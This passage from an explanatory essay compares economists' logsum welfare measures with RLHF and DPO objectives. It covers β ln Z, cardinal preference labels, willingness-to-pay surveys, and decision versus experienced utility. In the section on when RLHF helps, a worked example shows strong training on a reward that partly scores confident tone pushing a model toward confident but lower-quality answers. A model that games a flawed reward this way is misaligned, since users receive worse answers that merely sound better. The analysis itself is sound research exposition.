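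The commuter example shows why the two agree. After the improvement to the train, 62 percent take it, and the calculated utility of the options people choose averages −0.689. The entropy of a 62–38 split is 0.663. Their sum, −0.026, is the logsum. In the economist's model, the 0.663 is the average noise in the options people choose. Among people who choose an option with probability P, the noise in that option averages −ln P above an ordinary draw, which is 0.47 for train passengers and 0.97 for bus passengers. It is higher for bus passengers because the bus has a lower calculated utility, so people need stronger unseen reasons to choose it.

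The equivalence also holds for choices over time. Kang shows that dynamic discrete choice (the family that includes Rust's engine model) and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning predict the same behaviour from the same rewards, so no record of behaviour can show which model is true. According to econirl's documentation page *Soft Bellman and DDC-MaxEnt Equivalence*, the size of the noise has to equal the weight on entropy. The entropy must also come only from people's choices. Ziebart's 2008 version also included randomness in the environment, and Rawat and Rust explain that this biased it towards risky actions when outcomes were uncertain. The 2010 version corrected this. Researchers can now use one method for both kinds of model, as *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) does.

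But identical behaviour doesn't imply identical welfare. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economic model, the entropy term represents rewards that people can see and the analyst can't. In inverse reinforcement learning, it represents a direct preference for randomising, and they see no clear reason why anyone would have that preference. Zeng and colleagues describe other economic models, in which departing from a default way of choosing lowers people's utility, perhaps because their capacity to process information is limited. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this loss, the result is exactly the RLHF formula. If a habitual bus passenger finds it tiring to think hard about the train, it makes sense to subtract that effort from their welfare. In RLHF, the penalty is part of the developer's objective and isn't a loss to any user.

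### Choosing an answer and being given one

Suppose a dispatcher assigns 62 percent of commuters to the improved train and the rest to the bus, without knowing who has a bad knee. The shares are the same as when people choose for themselves, but average utility falls from −0.026 to −0.689, because the noise benefits commuters only when they can act on it. The loss is worth €1.33 a trip.

A language model that draws its answers from p\* is like the dispatcher. It can respond to what the prompt reveals about a user, but the reward already depends on the prompt. The model has no information about the user's other reasons for preferring one answer to another, so its random choice doesn't favour answers that fit those reasons. If rewards measure benefit, the user's expected benefit is the average reward.

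If the starting model gives two answers with equal probability, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, then with β = 1 the trained model gives the better answer 73 percent of the time. The user gets the average reward, 0.73. Subtracting the penalty of 0.11 gives β ln Z, which is 0.62.

Variety can still have value if someone uses it to make a choice. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares RLHF with a system that keeps a wide range of answers and selects among them after learning what the user wants. RLHF helps users who share the training objective, but it makes the model less useful for other objectives. Commuters suffer a similar loss when a bus route closes. The penalty in RLHF discourages the model from abandoning its original range of answers, but β sets the weight of that penalty regardless of how much users value the variety.

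### A setting that the developer controls

In economics, the size of the noise is a fact about the people choosing, and dividing by the price coefficient removes the analyst's arbitrary unit. In RLHF, β is a setting. This is how it affects the example with two answers:

| β | Probability of the better answer | Average reward | β ln Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
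| 0.5 | 88% | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Developers choose β for practical reasons. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5. *BASIS* (2026) describes a training method that selects a new β at every step. Brantley, Chen and colleagues use two values in the same training run in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025). They train models to solve maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each problem, they sample eight answers from the starting model and estimate β ln Z with β = 0.5, because a larger β gives a smoother estimate. They then train with β = 0.001 so that the model can move further from where it started.

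If two of the eight answers are correct, the estimate is 0.48. With β = 0.001, the same answers would give 0.999. Using both settings is reasonable engineering, and the method achieved accuracy similar to its competitors' in as little as half the training time. But if β ln Z measured an answer's value to a student, choosing a smoother estimate would reduce that value by about half.

Reward models are less reliable for unfamiliar answers, so a model that drifts a long way may harm users in ways the reward doesn't capture. This is a good reason to penalize drift, and someone could argue that β ln Z measures welfare because the penalty stands for that harm. But β would then have to equal the expected harm from each unit of drift, and none of these methods chooses β by estimating that harm.

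RLHF accounts for the noise in people's choices in the reward model, where the Bradley–Terry formula fixes its size at 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that when developers then apply a separate β, the trained model can fail to match people's preferences even if the reward model is perfect. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer one answer to another, which implies a reward gap of 0.85. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.98 percent of the time. If β is 1 but the starting model gives that answer only 10 percent of the time, the trained model gives it 21 percent of the time.

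Xiao and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 would produce the 70–30 split. In their experiments, a version adapted to natural language reduced the mismatch by 29 percent for one language model and 41 percent for another. With the exact bonus, the maximum value of the training objective is ln Σ exp(r), the economist's logsum for the people who compared the answers. But the model has no information about which users belong to the 30 percent, so it gives them the majority's answer as often as it gives it to everyone else. They therefore don't get the benefit that the entropy term represents when people choose for themselves.

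### Why DPO never learns the logsum

If we add 5 to both rewards in the example, β ln Z rises from 0.62 to 5.62 with β = 1, and from 0.93 to 5.93 with β = 0.1, but the trained model doesn't change. Comparisons don't determine each prompt's constant, so they don't determine β ln Z either.

This is easy to see in DPO. It uses the reward formula from step 2 above, and the β ln Z term cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so the training penalty is the same whatever value that term takes. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO in effect selects the version of the reward for which Z equals 1 on every prompt. In the example with β = 1, the rewards of 1 and 0 become 0.38 and −0.62, and so would rewards of 6 and 5. A logsum calculated from these rewards would be zero for every prompt, whether it asked for a birthday message or urgent medical advice. In Rawat's engine example, the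 terms that DPO discards are 0.76 at low mileage and −0.10 at high mileage.

Calculating Z, as some methods do, doesn't solve the problem. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. Quantiles have the same distribution on every prompt, so Z can be calculated exactly, but β ln Z is then also the same on every prompt (0.54 when β = 1).

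The logsum, β ln Z, is still useful in training as a baseline. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses β ln(p\* / p₀), which measures how far an action's value exceeds β ln Z, to help identify the steps where an AI agent made progress. A baseline only has to be the same for all the actions available at a given step.

### Where the logsum does measure welfare

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) uses a logsum to measure how much simulated customers benefit when language models set the prices. In one of its markets, consumer surplus per period is

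(100 / 4) × ln(1 + Σ exp(8 − 4 × price))

where the sum runs over the sellers. There are 100 customers, each extra unit of price lowers utility by 4, and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing, which has a utility of zero. A package of changes to how the researchers deployed the pricing agents raised the surplus from 33.7 to 66.1, close to the 71.5 that customers would get in the standard competitive equilibrium. The noise belongs to the customers, who choose for themselves, and the price coefficient converts their gains into money. All this holds by assumption in a simulation, but it is the right set of assumptions for the formula.

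Researchers can also use methods from inverse reinforcement learning on data that have a price and a zero point. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues examined how people read fiction in instalments. A neural network processed the text of the chapters, much as a reward model processes an answer. Readers could stop at any time, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero, which let them separate the appeal of the current chapter from the prospect of later ones. Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even when the model fits people's behaviour perfectly.

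In RLHF, a developer can use β ln Z to compare two starting models if the prompts, the reward model and β are the same for both. The prompt constants cancel in the comparison, and the model with the larger β ln Z allows a higher value of the training objective. To estimate how much users gain, the developer would instead need to compare average rewards and find out what a unit of reward is worth to the people who read the answers.

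## Can people be asked what a better answer is worth?

If choices between answers don't show how much an improvement matters, a developer could ask people directly. Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that ordinal labels can't guarantee finding the best language model, tried this in August 2025. They hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, to judge more than 25,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, the labeler picked the better answer and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. The labelers reported that this took 6 to 10 percent longer than just picking the better answer.

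The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, looks sensible at the extremes. One labeler valued a full explanation of common data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". Another pair contained two adequate explanations of "nuclear family", and the better one was worth 0.13.

### From payments to rewards

To use the payments, Whitfill and Slocum replace the Bradley–Terry penalty with a squared error:

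penalty = (reward of better answer − reward of worse answer − stated payment)²

Suppose a labeler would pay $3 for the better medical advice and $0.50 for the better birthday message, and the network gives both pairs a reward gap of 1. The penalties are the squared differences, 4 and 0.25, and training reduces them by widening the medical gap toward 3 and narrowing the birthday gap toward 0.5. The Bradley–Terry penalty would widen both gaps, because it always falls as a gap grows. Whitfill and Slocum changed DPO in the same way, and used that version in their experiments because it needs less computing power.

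With enough data, the method finds the developer's preferred language model if the payments are accurate and utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $5 matters as much as five improvements worth $1. Linearity is the no-income-effects assumption again. It is reasonable for small sums, but less so for advice that could prevent a serious illness, because what people would pay for such advice depends on what they can afford.

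The payments also leave each prompt's zero point unknown, because labelers never compare an answer with no answer.

### How well it worked

The most direct test used pairs of language models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which model they preferred overall. In this setting, DPO chooses the model whose answers the labeler prefers on more prompts, while the new method chooses the model whose answers the labeler said they would pay more for in total. If someone would pay $5 for model 1's medical advice and $1 for each of model 2's two birthday messages, DPO chooses model 2 and the new method chooses model 1.

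The new method picked the labeler's preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, while DPO did so in 83.3 percent. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where the new method was right 44 times and DPO 16 times. These add up to more than 48 because either choice counted as right when the labeler was indifferent. So counting wins was usually enough, but the payments helped a lot when it wasn't.

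This is the best evidence in the paper, but Whitfill and Slocum piloted several ways of arranging the labelling and expanded the one that gave promising results, which tends to make an effect look larger than it is.

In a second experiment, an existing reward model replaced the labelers and supplied exact reward gaps. Training on these gaps led to an average reward about 50 percent higher than DPO's. This shows how useful accurate measures of preference strength would be, but the experiment did not test whether people can provide them.

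The third experiment trained a small language model on the real payments:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the labeler's preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

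The new method loses some accuracy on style and gains some on substance, which is the pattern one would hope for. But the differences are mostly small, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them. The results also depend heavily on β, the weight on the drift penalty, which is 0.1 in the table. With a β of 0.01, the new method's score in the first row rises to 65 percent, against 50 percent for DPO. With a β of 0.25, both methods score 34 percent, which is worse than chance.

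Whitfill and Slocum also report that the new method predicted payments outside its training data with 56 percent less error than DPO. The new method had an advantage, because only it had trained on payments. Still, the result shows that the payments aren't pure noise, since a network couldn't learn to predict them if they were.

### What happened to the dollar

The trained rewards aren't in dollars, although labelers stated amounts of money for some of the labels. Whitfill and Slocum collected other labels by giving a reference improvement a value of 1 and asking for values relative to it, and they included both kinds in the dataset. They then divided each labeler's values by that labeler's standard deviation. If one labeler says $1 and $5 for two improvements and another says $10 and $50, their labels become identical.

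They justify this by pointing out that multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change which language model is best. That is true of one person's rewards, but here five people's labels train a single network, each person's labels are divided by a different number, and each training example comes from only one labeler. If one labeler happened to see mostly trivial differences and another mostly serious ones, dividing by the spread would make the two sets look equally important. Keeping the dollars would avoid this but give more influence to whoever named larger sums. The labelers also sometimes disagreed, with agreement of about 67 percent on a small set of shared examples.

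Another difficulty is that the labelers hadn't asked the questions themselves. Someone earning about $15 an hour to read a stranger's question about ibuprofen has to imagine what a safe answer would be worth, and to whom. Whitfill and Slocum can set this aside because they want to satisfy the developer's preference, and say they aren't combining the preferences of a society. A developer can therefore use the payments to decide which improvements to prioritise, but they aren't estimates of what users gain.

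### Stated and real payments

The labelers never had to pay. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, as evidence that stated and real payments aren't very different. That is a generous reading of the meta-analysis, which found a median ratio of stated to real payments of 1.35 but a mean of 2.60, across 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The mean is higher because people in some studies hugely exaggerated what they would pay.

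Other reviews disagree about the size of the gap. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that people overstated what they would pay by 21 percent on average. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* puts the exaggeration at a factor of two, and *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* puts it at a factor of 3.2. The kind of good may explain part of the disagreement, since Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at things people buy for themselves, and Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that people exaggerate more about public goods. A better chatbot answer is closer to a consumer good, so the lower figures may be more relevant.

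Exaggeration is a problem for training if people overstate some values more than others. Overstating everything by the same percentage would only rescale the rewards. Suppose a set of better birthday messages is really worth $3 to someone and a piece of better medical advice $2.50. If they overstate the messages by 20 percent and the advice by 50 percent, the stated values are $3.60 and $3.75, and the advice wrongly ranks higher. Schmidt and Bijmolt find that people exaggerate more for more valuable products and for specialty goods. One likely reason is that a budget limits what people really pay but not what they say they would pay.

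Economists have ways to give people a reason to answer truthfully. In a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, a person states the most they would pay for the better answer, and then a price is drawn at random. If they say $3 and the price is $2, they pay $2 and get the better answer. If the price is $4, they keep their money and get the worse one. Overstating is risky because they might pay more than the better answer is worth to them, while understating might make them miss a price they would have accepted.

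Selling answers this way is hard because people have to read both to know how much better one is, and by then they already have the information. An experimenter could sell the better answer before people read it, but would then be measuring what they expect from it. Stories and other entertainment may be easier to sell, because people can read part of a text and pay for the rest. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) used real incentives with 654 participants to compare how people assess creative writing with what they are willing to pay for it.

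### Lotteries and fixed budgets

Whitfill and Slocum suggest lotteries as another way to measure importance. We could offer someone a choice between the better birthday message for certain and some chance of the better medical advice. They would get the worse version of whichever better answer they didn't receive. If they are indifferent when the chance is 20 percent, the improvement in the message is worth a fifth as much to them as the improvement in the advice.

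Lotteries measure the kind of preference strength a developer needs when outcomes are uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an AI system choosing between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. The right choice depends on how much worse the catastrophe is. But lotteries would be hard to use for the most important cases. If the advice mattered 500 times as much as the message, a person would be indifferent between getting the message for certain and a 0.2 percent chance of getting the advice, and few people can reliably tell whether their point of indifference is 0.2 percent or 0.5 percent.

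Whitfill and Slocum also suggest giving labelers a fixed budget of points to divide among improvements, which forces them to weigh prompts against each other. A labeler with 100 points might give 90 to the medical advice and 10 to the message. But the value of a point depends on which improvements are in the set. The same message might get 50 points in a set of trivial improvements, so points from different sets are comparable only if the sets overlap or are similar.

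Some customers already have budgets of this kind. According to *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, certain subscriptions, including Copilot, come with a monthly allowance of computing points to spend across different models. A subscriber who uses a stronger model for a medical question has fewer points left for other requests. If they then use a weaker model for a birthday message, the choice shows where they expect a stronger model to help most. However, they choose before seeing either answer, and someone with plenty of points left at the end of the month has little reason to economise.

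### Response times and waiting

Response times, which helped a little in the simulations described earlier, need no extra questions. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the average speed at which evidence builds up equal to the reward gap. With the thresholds it uses, choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and

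reward gap = (share choosing the better answer − share choosing the worse) / (2 × average time)

A gap of 4.6 leads to a 99 percent majority and an average response time of 0.107 in the model's units. With a gap of 9.2, the majority is 99.99 percent and the time is 0.054. Telling these majorities apart would take many choices, but the average response time at the smaller gap is about twice as long. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds that response times add the most information to choices when preferences are strong.

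Even if the model is right, people also respond quickly to obvious typos, and the method has yet to prove itself on text. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three signals of strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared answers from language models. They used each signal to train reward models, which they tested on a benchmark called RewardBench 2:

- Response times were no help, perhaps because the labelers were also writing justifications and filling in other ratings.
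- Labelers' own descriptions of a preference as "slight" or "clear" raised the score by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.
- Agreement among the four people who judged each pair raised it by 3 points.

Agreement helps predict which answer people will prefer, which is mostly what such benchmarks test. But it only measures how often people choose one answer over another, so it is no better than other choice frequencies as a guide to importance.

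Waiting time is a more promising measure because people have to give it up. A service could offer a quick answer now or a more careful one in 40 seconds, and vary the delay at random. If half of users are willing to wait 40 seconds for a certain kind of question, the median user expects the careful answer to be worth at least that much of their time. Users would be choosing for their own questions, and the service wouldn't need a payment system. But the results would be in seconds, and a second matters more to someone in a hurry than to someone who can do something else while they wait.

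To convert seconds into money, we would need to know how people trade one for the other. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough estimate for businesses. It compares companies that host the same model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to language models. A 1 percent higher price went with 1.11 percent less use, and a 1 percent longer wait for the first word went with 0.13 percent less. A 10 percent longer wait therefore went with about the same drop in use as a 1.2 percent higher price. OpenRouter's own software made some of these choices automatically, based on price and other features, so the estimate partly reflects how OpenRouter programmed it.

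### Real prices

It is hard to skip the surveys and estimate a price coefficient from what businesses pay for language models, because better models usually cost more. *State of AI* (2026) compares models on OpenRouter and finds that a 10 percent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, which it interprets as evidence that customers care little about price. Demirer and colleagues find a much stronger response when they compare the same model at different prices. We'd expect some of that difference anyway, because switching hosts is easier than switching models. But the response across models may also be weak because expensive models attract customers by being better, like the expensive trains with better seats. Using it as a price coefficient would then overstate the benefits.

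Past sales records often can't solve this problem. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) explains that companies set prices and products partly according to what they think customers will pay, and recommends randomly varying prices within a safe range. It also warns against counting people as having rejected an offer they never saw.

Even a perfect estimate would be for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, rather than for better answers. Businesses pay by the token, so a long, useless answer costs more than a short, correct one. Demirer and colleagues report that users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation and $0.16 for legal work. A cheap model may be good enough for many legal tasks, and a price is only the least that a purchase was worth to the buyer, so these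 figures don't show that a better answer is worth about nine times as much in search engine optimisation as in law.

Subscription prices are a little more informative about what a better answer is worth, because subscriptions often buy access to a better model. heise online's *Survey* reports that the minority of private users in Germany who pay for AI spend an average of €20 a month, and that 67 percent of them do so to get more powerful models. On average, these paying users must value the paid version at least €20 a month more than the free one. That amount covers many better answers, along with any other features of the subscription.

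### A month without AI

The most complete welfare estimates are for AI services as a whole. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. A logit model fitted to the replies estimates the share of people who would refuse each amount. When that share is plotted against the amount offered, the area under the curve is the average value of a month's access.

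In March 2026 the average value per user was $124.50 a month and the median was about $11, so a minority of users accounted for most of the value. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the estimate had risen to $183 billion by July because the number of users had grown, although the value per user had fallen slightly.

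This survey has a unit, the dollars offered, and a zero point, having no AI tools. Reward-model data lack both. The researchers chose the offers at random, so people who value AI more didn't systematically get higher ones. But the offers were hypothetical, and we know little about how that affects the sums people demand for giving something up. Murphy and colleagues left studies of such sums out of their analysis because there were so few. The calculation stops at $500, which makes the average too low because 12 percent of users refused that amount. It also leaves out effects on other people and harms such as addiction or the loss of skills.

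Dividing the value of chatbot access by the number of uses gives only an average, which can be far from the value of a particular answer. Someone who uses chatbots 300 times a month and would give them up for that month for $11 values each use at about 4 cents on average. They might have lost nothing if one birthday message had been slightly worse, because they could have asked again or edited it themselves, but they could have lost far more than $11 if the answer about ibuprofen had been wrong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also did not measure the value of one company's chatbot, because they asked about losing every AI tool at once. They found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A person who lost only one of these could switch to another, and might hardly notice.

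## When does a choice show what is good for the chooser?

People pay for what they expect to get, so even a perfectly measured payment can be a poor guide to how much they benefit. The logsum likewise measures how well off people are only if they choose what is best for them and then get what they expected. Economists can adjust the formula when either condition fails, but only with information that choices don't contain.

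### Taste or error

The logsum counts the noise in people's choices as real taste, which is why adding a second, equally good option raises it by 0.69. If the noise is error, the second option adds nothing, and the right measure is the expected calculated utility of the option people pick:

Σ_i P(i) × V_i

Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, measure welfare by weighting the true utility of each option by the probability that people choose it. If all the options are equally good, this measure stays the same however many there are.

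The two measures can even disagree about whether a change is good. Suppose the train has a utility of 0 and the bus −3, so 5 percent of commuters take the bus. The city then improves the bus to −2, and 12 percent take it. With the earlier price coefficient of 0.5, the logsum gives a benefit of 16 cents a trip. But if the noise is error, commuters lose 19 cents a trip on average, because more of them take the bus by mistake when the train is still much better for everyone. In that case, closing the bus route would leave them better off than they were before the improvement. Manski and Sheshinski warn against a simple rule here, since the best set of options to offer doesn't always grow as people make fewer mistakes.

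The noise could also be part taste and part error. If a fraction θ of each noise term is real, average welfare (up to a constant) is

Σ_i P(i) × V_i + θ × (−Σ_i P(i) ln P(i))

Setting θ to 1 gives the logsum, and setting it to 0 gives the error measure. Commuters gain €1.39 a trip from having a bus as well as an equally good train if all the noise is real, but only €0.69 if half of it is. People make the same choices whatever θ is, so choice data can't reveal it.

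McFadden (2017) calls the noise terms approximations added for convenience, and says that if they make much difference to the compensation, an analyst should respecify the model to rely on them less. New products are a particular problem because each one adds another draw of noise. The logsum for a hundred equally good options is 4.6 higher than for one option, which would be worth €9.21 a trip. Gong (2023) finds that logit noise can lead to implausibly large estimates of the benefits of new products, and develops a model that doesn't need the noise.

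McFadden points out that analysts generally need to see the same person choose repeatedly to separate stable preferences from passing whims. A commuter who takes the bus every day probably has a lasting reason, while one who alternates may be choosing carelessly or may have a knee that hurts only on some days.

People can consistently make choices that are bad for them. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Zhu, 2026) compares two accounts of why adolescents start smoking. In one, smokers carry out a stable plan that serves their goals. In the other, cues trigger choices that go against their long-run interests. Both accounts predict the same uptake, response to anticipated price changes and stated wish to stop, but only the second implies that smokers are making a mistake. Zhu argues that brain measurements could in principle help distinguish the accounts, but that no data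 can settle which standard of welfare to use.

Limited attention can also look like ordinary taste. Patel (2025) models shoppers who consider only products priced below some threshold and choose their favourite among those. An important class of random utility models can produce some of the same choices. In an ordinary choice model, a €1 price rise can't leave a shopper worse off by more than €1, because they could still buy the product and pay the extra €1. But a shopper who stops considering a favourite product when its price rises by €1 could lose much more.

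### What people expect and what they get

Economists call the utility that drives a choice decision utility, and the utility that the outcome delivers experienced utility. McFadden gives several reasons why they might differ, including misleading advertising, unrealistic beliefs about risk, whims and addiction. Train (2015), in *Welfare calculations in discrete choice models when anticipated and experienced attributes differ*, shows how to calculate consumer surplus when a product turns out not to be what people expected. McFadden's version keeps the logsum for decision utility and adds a correction:

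average experienced utility = logsum of decision utilities + Σ_i P(i) × (experienced V_i − decision V_i)

The probabilities still come from decision utilities, because people choose before they find out what they will get.

The railway promised to raise the train's utility from −1 to −0.5 and failed to deliver. If commuters believe the promise, 62 percent take the train and the logsum rises by 0.281. The correction is 62 percent of −0.5, or −0.311. Commuters are therefore 0.030 worse off than if the railway had promised nothing, a loss of 6 cents a trip. Compared with what the railway promised, they lose 0.311, or 62 cents a trip.

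McFadden explains that the right comparison depends on what the company did wrong. The loss is 62 cents if it broke a contract to improve the train, but only 6 cents if it did nothing worse than advertise falsely. The 6-cent loss falls entirely on the 12 percent of commuters who switched to the train and would have been better off on the bus. Those who would have taken the train anyway lost nothing, since the truth wouldn't have changed their choice.

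### A streaming service that shares data

McFadden's paper includes a study by Train of video streaming. In a survey, 260 people each made 11 choices between four hypothetical services and no subscription. On average, they would pay $3.95 a month to see new shows and films sooner, and $2.71 a month to stop a service from sharing their personal information and viewing habits. But tastes varied so much that, according to the fitted model, 34 percent of people would like a service to share their data, because they value targeted marketing.

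The application then imagines that Hulu, which had about 6 million subscribers, shared this information without telling anyone. (The choice of Hulu was arbitrary.) The loss depends on whether the offence was sharing the data or keeping quiet about it:

| Offence | Who gains or loses, in millions of dollars a month | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the data | Subscribers who dislike sharing lose 30.4; subscribers who like it gain 7.5 | 22.9 |
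| Not disclosing it | Subscribers who would have avoided Hulu lose 13.0; non-subscribers who would have joined lose 3.5 | 16.5 |

In the first case, Hulu would have to pay $30.4 million a month to compensate everyone it harmed, because it couldn't collect the gains from the others. The net loss is $3.81 per subscriber, well above the population average of $2.71. Hulu was the only service in the example with fast access to new content, and people who want fast access also tend to dislike sharing. About a third of its subscribers would have chosen differently if they had known.

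People in the survey chose between services whose data policies they knew, which made this calculation possible. Experienced utility here means how people value a service when they have the facts, so the correction accounts for missing information but not for people misjudging what they will enjoy. McFadden says economists have no accepted general theory of welfare for people whose tastes turn out to differ from what they expected.

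Outside evidence can sometimes correct for the mistaken beliefs behind a choice. McFadden describes a method for valuing health insurance that replaces people's beliefs about their medical costs with the actual probabilities. If someone expects bills of $1,000 when the true average is $3,000, a plan that pays half their bills is worth $1,000 more to them than they think, even before counting the protection from risk.

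### Choosing for someone else

A commuter rides the train they choose, but a labeler is often paid to choose an answer for someone else, following the developer's guidelines, after a brief look at the text. The labeler doesn't bear the consequences if the advice about ibuprofen is wrong. The label may therefore differ from what the user would have chosen, which may itself differ from what would have helped them. To correct a reward the way Train corrects consumer surplus, a developer would need to know the actual benefit of each answer in the same units as the reward, and comparisons of answers don't provide this.

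Zhu argues that a developer who uses a reward as a proxy for what is good for the user must state a standard of welfare and defend it separately from the reward model.

One practical improvement is to let people judge answers after seeing what happens next. Someone might approve of advice to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, but a blood pressure reading a week later could reveal a problem. *RLHS* (2025) studies this idea using simulated consequences. It proves that as evaluators see further ahead, their estimate of the difference in value between two AI systems approaches the true difference exponentially fast. Ordinary RLHF is the case where they see no later steps. The proof assumes that evaluators correctly value the consequences they see, apart from logit noise in their choices. If those consequences are simulated, the simulation must also predict them accurately.

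### When RLHF makes people better off

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* proves that RLHF can't reduce welfare, and usually raises it, if two conditions hold. First, the reward must equal the answer's true quality, which the paper defines as the probability that the answer is acceptable. Second, the objective in use must be fixed and must never fall when quality rises.

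The proof relies on the formula for the trained model, in which better answers get a larger multiplier, exp(reward / β). If three equally likely answers have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, training with β = 0.5 changes their probabilities to 15, 26 and 59 percent and raises average quality from 0.53 to 0.69. Training never lowers the chance of reaching any given minimum quality.

The same argument works if the reward only ranks the answers to each prompt correctly, since better answers would still get larger multipliers. So if the mix of prompts stays the same, someone can claim that RLHF helps users without knowing what a unit of reward is worth, though they can't say how much it helps. They also need an independent reason to believe the ranking is correct, because the theorem assumes it.

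If the reward is partly wrong, stronger training can make the results worse. Suppose the reward is 60 percent quality and 40 percent confident tone. A plain answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0 for confidence, so its reward is 0.54. A confident answer scores 0.5 for quality and 1 for confidence, so its reward is 0.70. If both answers are equally likely before training, average quality starts at 0.70. It falls to 0.68 with weaker training (β = 1) and to 0.52 with stronger training (β = 0.05).

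The guarantee can also fail when the objective varies, even if the reward was right for the training objective. Suppose a careful answer scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for brevity, while a short one scores 0.5 and 0.9. A developer who gives safety 80 percent of the weight and brevity the rest assigns them rewards of 0.76 and 0.58. With β = 0.05 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model gives the careful answer 97 percent of the time, which raises the average score on the developer's objective from 0.67 to 0.76. But when the user is in a hurry and safety deserves only 30 percent of the weight, the same training lowers the average score from 0.60 to 0.42. A system that chose between the answers after learning what the user needed could score 0.78.

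That alternative is idealised because it requires knowing the user's objective and searching every possible answer. The paper acknowledges that RLHF may be the better choice when generating and comparing many answers takes too long. The problem also shrinks if the prompt reveals what the user needs, since the reward can then depend on that need.

### When someone else may be a better judge

A user who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with the tablets they already take may not be able to tell a good answer from a dangerous one. A pharmacist with time to check could judge better what will help, despite having no personal stake. McFadden accepts that a well-meaning regulator may be justified in intervening when people are poorly informed or unable to look after their own interests.

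Manski and Sheshinski analyse this trade-off in medicine. Clinical guidelines are based on limited facts about a patient, and the clinician usually knows more. If clinicians used the extra information perfectly, it would be better to let them decide. Since they don't, following the guidelines can be better for patients.

How well a choice shows what is good for the chooser depends on how often people's errors change the decision and how much harm each wrong decision does. If a treatment is worthwhile above a 10 percent risk of disease, someone whose risk is 30 percent but who believes it is 80 percent still makes the right choice. Someone whose risk is 8 percent but who believes it is 12 percent makes the wrong one, even though their estimate is much closer to the truth. Similarly, a pharmacist's label is valuable if users would often pick harmful advice. For a birthday message to a colleague,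 the user's own choice is probably the better guide, because the user knows the colleague and the labeler doesn't.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received probability estimates from an AI system. The researchers had told them that the estimates were well calibrated, but many overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. This supports the view that people can choose badly even with good information. It is also a reason not to trust a label just because an expert supplied it.

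Knowing how well each option works on average doesn't settle who should choose. Suppose treatment A would help 60 percent of patients and treatment B would help 50 percent. A planner who gives everyone A helps 60 percent. If patients choose for themselves, Manski and Sheshinski's result implies that anywhere from 10 to 100 percent could benefit, depending on how many patients would be helped by both treatments and how well patients choose. They conclude that planners rarely know enough to identify the best policy, and that economists should treat planners as prone to error too. The same applies to the people who write the labelling guidelines in RLHF.

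## What would justify adding one person's numbers to another's?

Even if everyone chose what was best for them, most decisions would still help some people and harm others. A faster train may skip small stations, and a language model trained to write shorter answers will please some users and annoy others. To decide whether such a change is good overall, economists and AI developers usually add up the gains and losses. Choices alone don't justify this, because each person's utility has its own unit.

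Suppose a new timetable raises Anna's utility by 3 and lowers Ben's by 2, so the total rises by 1. If we double all of Ben's utilities, noise included, he makes exactly the same choices as before. But now he loses 4, and the total falls by 1. (The unknown zero points do no harm here, because they cancel when we compare the two timetables.)

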